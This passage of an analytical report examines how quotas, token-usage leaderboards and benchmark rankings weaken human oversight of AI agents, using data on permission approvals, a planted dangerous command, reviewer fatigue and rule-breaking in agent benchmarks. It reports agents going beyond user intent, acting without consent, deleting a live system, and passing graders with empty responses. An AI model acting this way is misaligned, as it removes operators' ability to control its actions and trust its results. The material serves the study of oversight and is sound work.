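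The decline weakens the claim that faster delivery must mean more injuries. It is less useful for judging whether higher targets endanger workers, because a company can also speed up delivery by opening warehouses closer to its customers, and Amazon redesigned some workstations during the same period.

Regulators have had mixed success. Washington State cited Amazon for unsafe work in 2021 and 2022, but an administrative agency overturned the citations, and the state planned to appeal. In December 2024, Amazon settled federal cases by agreeing to pay $145,000 and take measures against strain injuries across its US sites. In August 2026, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, extended its warehouse inspection program for another five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Two months later,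 a coalition of labor and community groups asked New York's labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026).

Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) summarizes the latest national data, for 2025. The data cover all private employers, so they can't show whether Amazon's warehouses have become safer since 2023.

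### Monitoring, stress and risk-taking

Amazon enforces its pace with both monitoring and discipline. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) studied electronic monitoring in general, combining 94 samples that covered 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it did increase stress. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

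*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behavior, such as breaking rules or wasting time. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people in counterproductive behavior. Some of that correlation could also arise because companies monitor staff more closely where misconduct is already common. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, most without rankings, and describe the people being monitored, not their supervisors.

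In an OECD study, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries. They found algorithmic management in 90% of the American firms, 79% of the European ones on average, and 40% of the Japanese ones. Although 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, 64% had at least one concern about them. The most common concern was unclear accountability (28%), followed by difficulty in following the tools' logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each).

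Unclear accountability could have its largest effect on managers' tolerance of risk, because they can blame the software. But the survey measured managers' opinions, not whether they accepted more risk when they used the tools.

Delivery and ride-hailing drivers often have no human supervisor to appeal to, and they bear much of the danger themselves. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward (2019) surveyed more than 200 people in Britain who drove or rode for app-based and similar work. Of these, 47% agreed that time pressure can make them exceed the speed limit, and 30% agreed that it can make them run a red light. The survey had no comparison group of drivers without such pressure, so it can't show how much of the risk the apps caused. Still, many of the people surveyed knew they were breaking traffic law to save time, even though a crash could injure them. A supervisor who approves an agent's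 refund faces no such danger, so she has less to stop her from breaking rules under time pressure.

### Laws on quotas and human oversight

Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet and of the penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the restroom or following safety law. Workers can also request records of their own work speed.

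In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon had argued that it didn't need to, because it compared workers with their peers instead of setting quotas. The commissioner rejected that argument, implying that she considers a ranking to be a quota if workers face discipline for coming last. Amazon appealed.

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, so quotas come under scrutiny where they may be causing harm. Senator Markey's office (2024) announced a federal bill that would ban dangerous speed quotas.

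The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms must tell them what the software monitors and how it makes decisions. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask a human to review important decisions. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers. Platforms may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

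The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to override it, and it bars employers from punishing them for doing so. It doesn't cover Amazon's ordinary warehouse employees or people who supervise AI agents, although the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

Most of these protections are not yet in national law. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to adopt them, and only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by December 1, and about half of the remaining countries were debating theirs (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

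### Central thresholds for AI agents

Managers' loss of discretion is the part of the Amazon case that best applies to AI agents. Suppose a company removes approval requirements from the fastest 20% of its agents every month. That rule resembles Amazon's 5% rule because some agents will always qualify, however many mistakes they make. A support manager might notice that one of them skips identity checks, but to stop it she would have to challenge company policy instead of deciding for herself. If she expects blame for slowing the agent down and none for following the rule, she will probably leave it alone.

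A central threshold can also make supervision safer. Elderwand's limit would have protected pickers from managers who wanted more speed, and a fixed rule that a human must approve any refund above $100 would protect the support manager from similar pressure. It matters whether the company bases the threshold on evidence of harm, and whether people can override it to be more cautious without being punished.

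The injury rates don't apply to AI agents, because working fast doesn't harm them. Their mistakes usually harm customers, who never see the dashboard. Unlike an injured picker, who knows that something is wrong, a customer may never learn that an agent sent her refund to someone else.

The person who reviews an agent's requests could end up in much the same position as a warehouse picker. If her company expects her to clear 250 requests an hour, she has about 14 seconds for each. If ten of them need five minutes each, she has 2.5 seconds for each of the others. She could meet the target only by approving or refusing most requests without reading them.

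## AI usage leaderboards and the approval of agents' actions

In 2026, several technology companies ranked their staff by how much AI they used rather than how much work they finished. Many were software engineers who run coding agents and approve the agents' proposed actions, so they are both operators and supervisors. Their position is closer to the support manager's than to that of a precinct commander or warehouse manager, who supervises people.

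### Leaderboards at five companies

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. Munis (2026), in *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete*, reports that the leaderboard tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, an average of about 700 million each. The top-ranked employee used 281 billion, which could have cost Meta about $1.4 million.

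The leaderboard closed two days after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it. According to the closing notice, this was because people had shared the leaderboard's data outside the company; the notice did not mention waste. Meta reportedly also has an official dashboard that tracks its engineers' token use.

| Company | What the ranking counted | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|
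| Meta | Tokens per employee | Closed the leaderboard in April 2026 |
| Amazon | Tokens, and activity on its coding platform, Kiro | Restricted who could see token counts, and closed the "KiroRank" leaderboard on May 29 |
| Microsoft | Tokens per employee | Told staff in August that AI use should lead to meaningful outcomes |
| Uber | Total use of AI tools | Capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool |
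| Shopify | Tokens per employee | Renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" |

Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were looking at them anyway. National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use* relays a Financial Times report that some of them had agents do pointless work to raise their totals. Fortune (2026) described KiroRank as another leaderboard that employees built themselves. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one of them after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Because employees thought their careers might depend on the result, these rankings can't show the effect of rank alone, as the German warehouse could.

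Some people cared more about avoiding the bottom than reaching the top. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, a Microsoft engineer described having AI build features nobody wanted, so as not to seem to use it too little. At Salesforce, developers could look up each other's spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average, which pushes the average up. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year.

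Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber's cap applies to each tool separately, so an engineer who uses two can spend $3,000 a month. Some Microsoft employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*.

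Shopify seems to have had less trouble, partly because its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looked into high totals before praising them. He told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are working on. The company also cuts off an employee's access when spending suddenly jumps, and the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and revealed faults in Shopify's own systems. A token count can therefore help people supervise agents if someone investigates high numbers.

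### What a token count rewards

A leaderboard that ranks engineers by token use measures input, so an engineer who fixes a fault with 10,000 tokens ranks below one who uses 10 million and fails. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reported that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the company's AI statistics to an increase in useful features for customers.

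Most of the waste in these accounts was expensive but not dangerous. For example, an engineer who asks an AI a question that the manual already answers puts nobody's data at risk. But a token ranking also gives people a reason to supervise agents less, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval. If an agent would use 2 million tokens in an hour of uninterrupted work but spends 15 minutes of each hour waiting, its operator could raise her hourly total by a third, from 1.5 million tokens to 2 million, by turning approvals off.

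In the model of the approval threshold, a task with no value has b = 0, so the organization would want the supervisor to refuse any action that might cause harm. She approves such an action only because of r, the value to her of a higher rank. Amazon employees were running some of their pointless tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool whose agents can start code deployments and sort email, and several of them worried about the security of agents that act on a user's behalf. An agent with that much access could do serious damage during a task that nobody needed. The reports describe inflated token counts but give no evidence that anyone loosened an agent's permissions to raise them.

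In *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Scott Wu, the CEO of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, proposed ranking people by output rather than token use. This would discourage pure waste, but it would again penalize asking for approval. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that in long tasks, agents produced the most code when people supervised them little. Easy tasks may need less supervision, so this doesn't show that less supervision makes agents more productive. Even so, a company that ranked engineers by how much code their agents wrote would tend to put those who supervised least at the top.

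### Outages and their causes

Amazon had several outages that news reports linked to AI. In December 2025, one of its cloud services went down for 13 hours. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), someone had misconfigured an AI agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same mistake could have happened with any tool. The company then required peer review for access to live systems.

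Both accounts trace the outage to incorrectly set permissions, which suggests a mistake more than a decision to accept a known risk. The leaderboards are also an unlikely cause, since Amazon did not begin tracking token use on them until 2026.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule. It said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. If Amazon's account is right, the problem was one of detection, because the engineer did not recognize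 that the advice was bad.

The most direct evidence linking usage pressure to carelessness comes from Meta, but it is one anonymous engineer's impression of a colleague's motives. The engineer told Gergely that some serious outages seemed to come from careless use of AI to write code, almost as if the person responsible cared more about producing a lot of code than about its quality.

Engineers who make more changes will cause more outages even if they review each change as carefully as before, so a rise in outages alone would not show that supervisors had become more tolerant of risk. To test for that, a company would need to compare the number of problems per change, for changes of similar difficulty, before and after it introduced a ranking. None of the published accounts of these companies makes that comparison.

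### What people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

A high approval rate alone can't establish that users click through permission prompts without reading them. Anthropic concludes that many users do this, and it may well be right. Suppose, however, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who blocks 60% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones approves about 97% of all requests. A supervisor who refuses 3% at random, without reading any, also approves 97% but lets through nearly all the dangerous ones.

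The 39% figure shows that users are willing to refuse. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they see a danger. A plan also usually describes a whole task in ordinary language, while a permission prompt may contain a single technical command. The support manager might similarly argue about the wording of a new refund policy, then approve 50 refunds under it without checking them closely.

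Many users avoid permission prompts by changing an agent's standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. The time saved is enough reason to make these changes, even for users who have never seen a leaderboard.

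### A planted command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command was planted for the test, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

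The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that keeps a human approval step as a backup may get much less protection than it expects, because the human tends to miss the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but it may have other causes. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. Fifty harmless prompts also give even an attentive person some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

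The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. In the threshold model, they bear almost none of the loss, so their thresholds are very high. People protecting their own company's systems may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. It published the figures to explain why it was making "auto mode", which replaces most prompts with the automated check, the default for many customers. It also advertises that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but teams that were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt it.

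The automated check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true share could be between about 9% and 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warns that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and concedes that anyone who already reviews every action carefully might be less safe with it.

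If auto mode's check is both faster and safer than a typical reviewer, a ranking by output could improve safety by encouraging people to use auto mode. But an agent in the unprotected mode skips every check, so checks never delay it. A ranking by pull requests therefore gives an engineer no reason to choose auto mode over the unprotected mode, unless the mistakes that auto mode blocks would have delayed her enough to lower her output.

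### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

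Experienced users may have become careless, like the support manager after 100 correct refunds. Anthropic favors the explanation that they supervise better, by watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Checking an agent less can be sensible if it makes fewer mistakes.

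The increase in interruptions only weakly supports Anthropic's reading, because people seldom seem to interrupt for safety. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically that an action looked dangerous.

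Experienced users may also have wanted more automation from their first week because they were heavy users. The study's approval data covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default setting.

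Watching and interrupting an agent works better when its actions can be undone. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but the support manager can't recall a payment by stopping the agent a minute later. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share is probably higher for customer service agents that issue refunds, so their supervisors have more reason to approve refunds in advance.

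### When more review lets more danger through

If people pay less attention as requests accumulate, an agent that asks too often could make its supervisor worse at stopping danger. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

q = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − N))

where n is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled and N is the number she can handle before her attention declines. With N = 25, she catches every dangerous action at first, 60% of them after 45 requests, and only 20% after 65 or more.

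An AI model rated the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. A simulated agent escalated the actions rated above a chosen score and carried out the rest without asking. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that it carried out without asking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
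| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An agent that asks for approval too rarely carries out dangerous actions on its own. If it asks too often, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention and she approves dangerous ones later. The best policy lies in between, and an agent should send more requests to a reviewer with more capacity.

No people took part in the simulation, and the result depends on Turan's assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous. In ordinary work, where dangerous requests are much rarer, the best share to escalate could be far below 64%.

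Reducing the number of requests might help less than Turan's simulation suggests. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Keeping such people as fresh as they were at the start would stop about 12 more of every 100 dangerous actions than they would stop after 50 prompts, but they would still miss about 83. Clearer requests or an automated check would probably help more.

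The simulation also suggests that rankings that penalize asking could reduce the danger that gets through if an agent escalates everything. But the simulated agent stops asking about the actions with the lowest risk scores, while a ranking by closed tickets rewards an agent equally for dropping any question that takes time. The ranking also keeps rewarding the agent for asking less after it has reached the best share of actions to escalate.

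### Fatigue, tolerance and the missing ranking

None of these studies compared people who could see a ranking with people who couldn't, so they can't show whether a ranking makes supervisors more tolerant of risk. The reports on leaderboards didn't measure approvals, and Anthropic measured them without a ranking.

The results do show that blocking can fall sharply with no change in incentives. Testers who saw the dangerous command late in the session were less than a third as likely to block it as those who saw it early, although nobody offered them a higher rank as the session went on. A company that saw a similar decline after introducing a dashboard could easily blame the ranking when the actual cause was fatigue.

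Signal detection theory suggests that the vendor would also need to count how often testers refused safe prompts. Suppose they refused 3% of safe prompts early in a session, the same share of permission prompts that real users refuse. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, while blocking 5% of dangerous commands instead of 17%, they had almost lost the ability to tell safe prompts from dangerous ones. If they instead refused only about 0.5% of safe prompts by then, they could tell the difference as well as before but needed much stronger suspicion to refuse. They could have become more tolerant of risk, or come to believe that dangerous commands were rarer.

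A ranking could also cause fatigue. An engineer who wants to climb a leaderboard of tokens used or tasks finished might run four agents at once instead of one. If each agent needs approval as often as before, she gets four times as many prompts an hour. She may then approve a dangerous command that she would have refused an hour earlier, even though she is no more willing to accept harm for the sake of her rank. Limiting how many agents she supervises at once would help.

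Companies that track only approval rates would probably miss both fatigue and greater tolerance among supervisors. When supervisors already approve 97% of requests, the rate can rise by at most three points. An increase to 98% looks trivial on a dashboard, but it means supervisors are refusing a third fewer requests, and some of the additional requests they approve may be dangerous.

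## Benchmark rankings in decisions to buy AI agents

The engineers in these studies worked with an agent that they or their employer had already chosen. Companies can base that choice partly on a public ranking from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that testers give to every product. If the ranking favors agents that finish tasks by ignoring rules, supervisors will receive more dangerous requests from the first day, even if their approval thresholds stay the same.

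### From a test score to a contract

Suppose the support manager's company wants to buy a customer service agent. A website ranks the products by the share of 500 customer problems they solved. A research group wrote the problems, and a program or an AI model graded how each product handled them. The company puts the top three on a shortlist, tries them on some of its own tickets, and signs a contract with one vendor. However good the company's trial is, it leaves out any careful agent that missed the shortlist because it lost points for stopping to ask.

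Little public evidence shows how buyers use benchmark rankings. A co-founder of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, said in a talk that its website helps millions of users choose between AI technologies. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), he added that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had recently cited its results when they released models. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and many visitors to a website buy nothing, but vendors would have little reason to cite rankings that customers ignored. The trade press also passes the results on to IT staff. For example, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) weighed independent test results against OpenAI's claims and an 83% price increase.

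In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that buying AI models had come to resemble buying other business software, with buyers scrutinizing benchmarks more closely. The firm had just invested in the company behind Chatbot Arena, a well-known leaderboard. Government guidance is even weaker evidence of how buyers behave, since it describes what they should do. In its 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, the US government tells agencies to use performance-based contracts and avoid depending on one vendor.

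It is therefore plausible that rankings influence shortlists, but the evidence is weak. Any estimate of how often they change which product a company buys would be a guess.

### Completing tasks without breaking rules

A completion score gives the same credit to an agent that asks before deleting a customer's record and to one that deletes it without asking. To separate the two, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business applications. The rules told agents, for example, to get the user's consent before an irreversible step and never to invent missing information. The main measure is

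completion under policy = tasks completed with no rule broken / all tasks

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no rule broken | Share of completed tasks that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 13% | 10% | 20% |

All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The agents ranked in the same order on both measures, so a buyer who looked only at completion would have picked the same winner but missed a large difference in how the agents handled consent. AgentWorkflowMemory broke the consent rules 37 times and WorkArena-Legacy only four times, so a manager who mainly fears unauthorized actions might prefer WorkArena-Legacy, which ranked second. WebVoyager's cleaner record is less impressive than it looks, because it seldom got far enough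 into a task for the rules to apply.

Completion under policy, which counts only tasks finished without breaking a rule, fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. A company that adds rules to an agent's instructions could therefore see a steady completion rate even as the agent breaks more rules.

The measure is poorly suited to actions that can do serious damage, because it counts a broken rule as no worse than an unfinished task. If Agent A closes 900 tickets a week and breaks a rule in 299 of them, it still ranks above Agent B, which closes 600 and breaks none. That might be acceptable if Agent A only forgot to add a note to the file, but not if it paid the wrong customers.

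Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also take severity into account. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Even this can hide what a buyer most needs to know. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks and an agent with serious ones in 2.5% both score 0.975. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit.

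Some current rankings factor in whether agents follow rules. One of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, AutomationBench-AA, measures the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without violating guardrails, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate also leaves out whether an agent can repeat a success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules, and checked whether the database ended up in the correct state. They introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times out of k. If an agent succeeds c times in n tries, the estimate for that task is

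pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

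Two agents can make the same number of mistakes and have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose one agent fails at random on 10% of tickets, while another always fails on the same 10%, such as refunds in a foreign currency, and never on the rest. Both make about 90 mistakes in 900 tickets, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. The second agent is much easier to supervise, because the manager can send every foreign refund to a human, whereas she can't tell which of the first agent's tickets to check.

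The best current models are far more consistent than GPT-4o was, at least on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four, an original and three slight variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86%.

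Most of the best model's failures were repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered about 91% of questions correctly four times in a row, but it did so on 97.5%. This seems similar to an agent that always fails on foreign refunds. But a failure on one question was a poor guide to failures on similar ones. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a set of four similar ones, it usually failed only one. A manager who found that an agent mishandled one customer's request might learn little about which other requests to check.

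These results come from Google researchers, whose own models finished behind two of OpenAI's. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy work. The questions also required no actions, and about 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for refunds. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so a company should not assume that the clerks an agent replaces would have passed a test of consistency.

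Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Different measures, different winners

Which product ranks first can depend on what is measured. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kelly and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on consistency and Claude Fable 5.2 ninth.

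GPT-6.2 Astra does much worse on a third measure, how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and divides the number a model gets wrong by the number it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

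A model that admits it doesn't know behaves somewhat like an agent that escalates. Ranking by correct answers alone gives no credit for this. The next table shows results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers, and the number of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5, are calculated from rounded figures that Artificial Analysis published before the two newest models came out.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong | Right minus ten times wrong |
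|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | −152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −105 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 54 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 28 |

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 is the best choice. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, Gemini 4 Carbon is best, and if it is ten times the reward, Gemini 4 Argon is. A buyer who uses someone else's ranking also accepts that person's estimate of how much a mistake matters.

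Composite scores can make that estimate hard to see. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy 8% of the weight in its index and not guessing 4%, so cutting a model's guessing rate from 50% to 11% would have added only about 1.6 points to its score. A simulated banking support test made up 14%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists that test among its older ones, and none of the nine tests in the current index is mainly about customer support. A company buying a support agent could easily mistake the index for a measure of how well a model would do that job.

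Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because they thought models should not refuse harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The researchers disclosed this, but a buyer who saw only the ranking could not tell whether a model had lost points for refusing harmless questions or for giving unreliable answers.

Rankings also change quickly. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, after changes to the index, it had them tied for first, with GPT-6 Astra costing $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 costing $7.63. A buyer could have chosen Claude Fable 5.1 for its higher rank on the first date and GPT-6 Astra for its lower cost on the second.

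### Problems with the rankings, and the operators' replies

Vendors can sometimes choose which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means users prefer the higher-scoring model in about 64% of comparisons. In experiments on the real site, submitting several versions helped even when the models were identical, because the submitter could keep the luckiest result.

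Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the site, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The site's operators also argued that vendors who submitted fewer models were not treated unfairly, because all vendors were free to submit more. That reply mainly addresses fairness between vendors, and buyers still can't tell how many versions a vendor tried.

Artificial Analysis has responded to the risk of gaming by hiding more of its questions. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of private test material to 40% of the index and dropped a science test on which the best models had become hard to tell apart. By the end of October, private data made up most of the index. It also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its test of factual knowledge. The scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which suggests that few models benefited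 from having seen the public questions.

Buyers can't inspect a private test for mistakes or check whether it resembles their own work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. Mistakes in benchmarks are common. For example, after 251 question sets passed a check with human volunteers, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of them because of problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. They found these problems before publishing, but less careful testers might miss them.

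A flawed grader can reward an agent for doing nothing. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In some of these tasks, the customer asked for a change that the airline's rules forbade, so the correct final database was unchanged. An agent that ignored the customer therefore received the same score as one that explained the rule.

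The cost of repeating tests is another reason many rankings give little information about reliability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 tests covering nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000. At the same price per test, however, a company could run 100 of its own tickets eight times each for about $1,500.

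The project also released its logs, so buyers can examine how an agent reached a result. It found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs. But in Kelly and colleagues' test of newer models, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 63.1% to 80.5%. A buyer therefore can't assume that paying for more computation will make an agent more dependable at a particular job.

### After the purchase

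No published study appears to have followed a company from seeing a benchmark ranking through to its supervisors' later decisions, so what happens after a purchase is largely conjecture. If a purchase affects supervision, it most likely does so through the savings that the vendor or the buyer promised.

Suppose an agent closes 120 tickets a day in a trial without approvals, so the company buys ten copies and plans for 1,200 a day. If the manager then requires approval on every tenth ticket, and each answer takes 10 minutes as in the earlier example, the agents close only 960. The shortfall of 240 looks like her failure to deliver the promised savings, although the trial never tested the agents with the approvals she needs. In the threshold model, the promise adds to r, her personal gain from letting an action go ahead.

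Even a benchmark that requires agents to ask for approval may ignore the time it takes a person to answer. In ST-WebAgentBench, a simulated user approved requests automatically, so agents spent almost no time waiting.

The company might also cut the staff who review requests. Ten such agents would generate 96 requests a day, which is a full day's work for one reviewer at five minutes each. If the savings plan eliminated that job and the manager had only two hours a day for reviews, she would have 75 seconds per request. She might then miss more of the dangerous requests, even though she was no more willing to accept them. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both planned staffing around what they expected AI to save, but the staff involved served customers and did not review an agent's actions.

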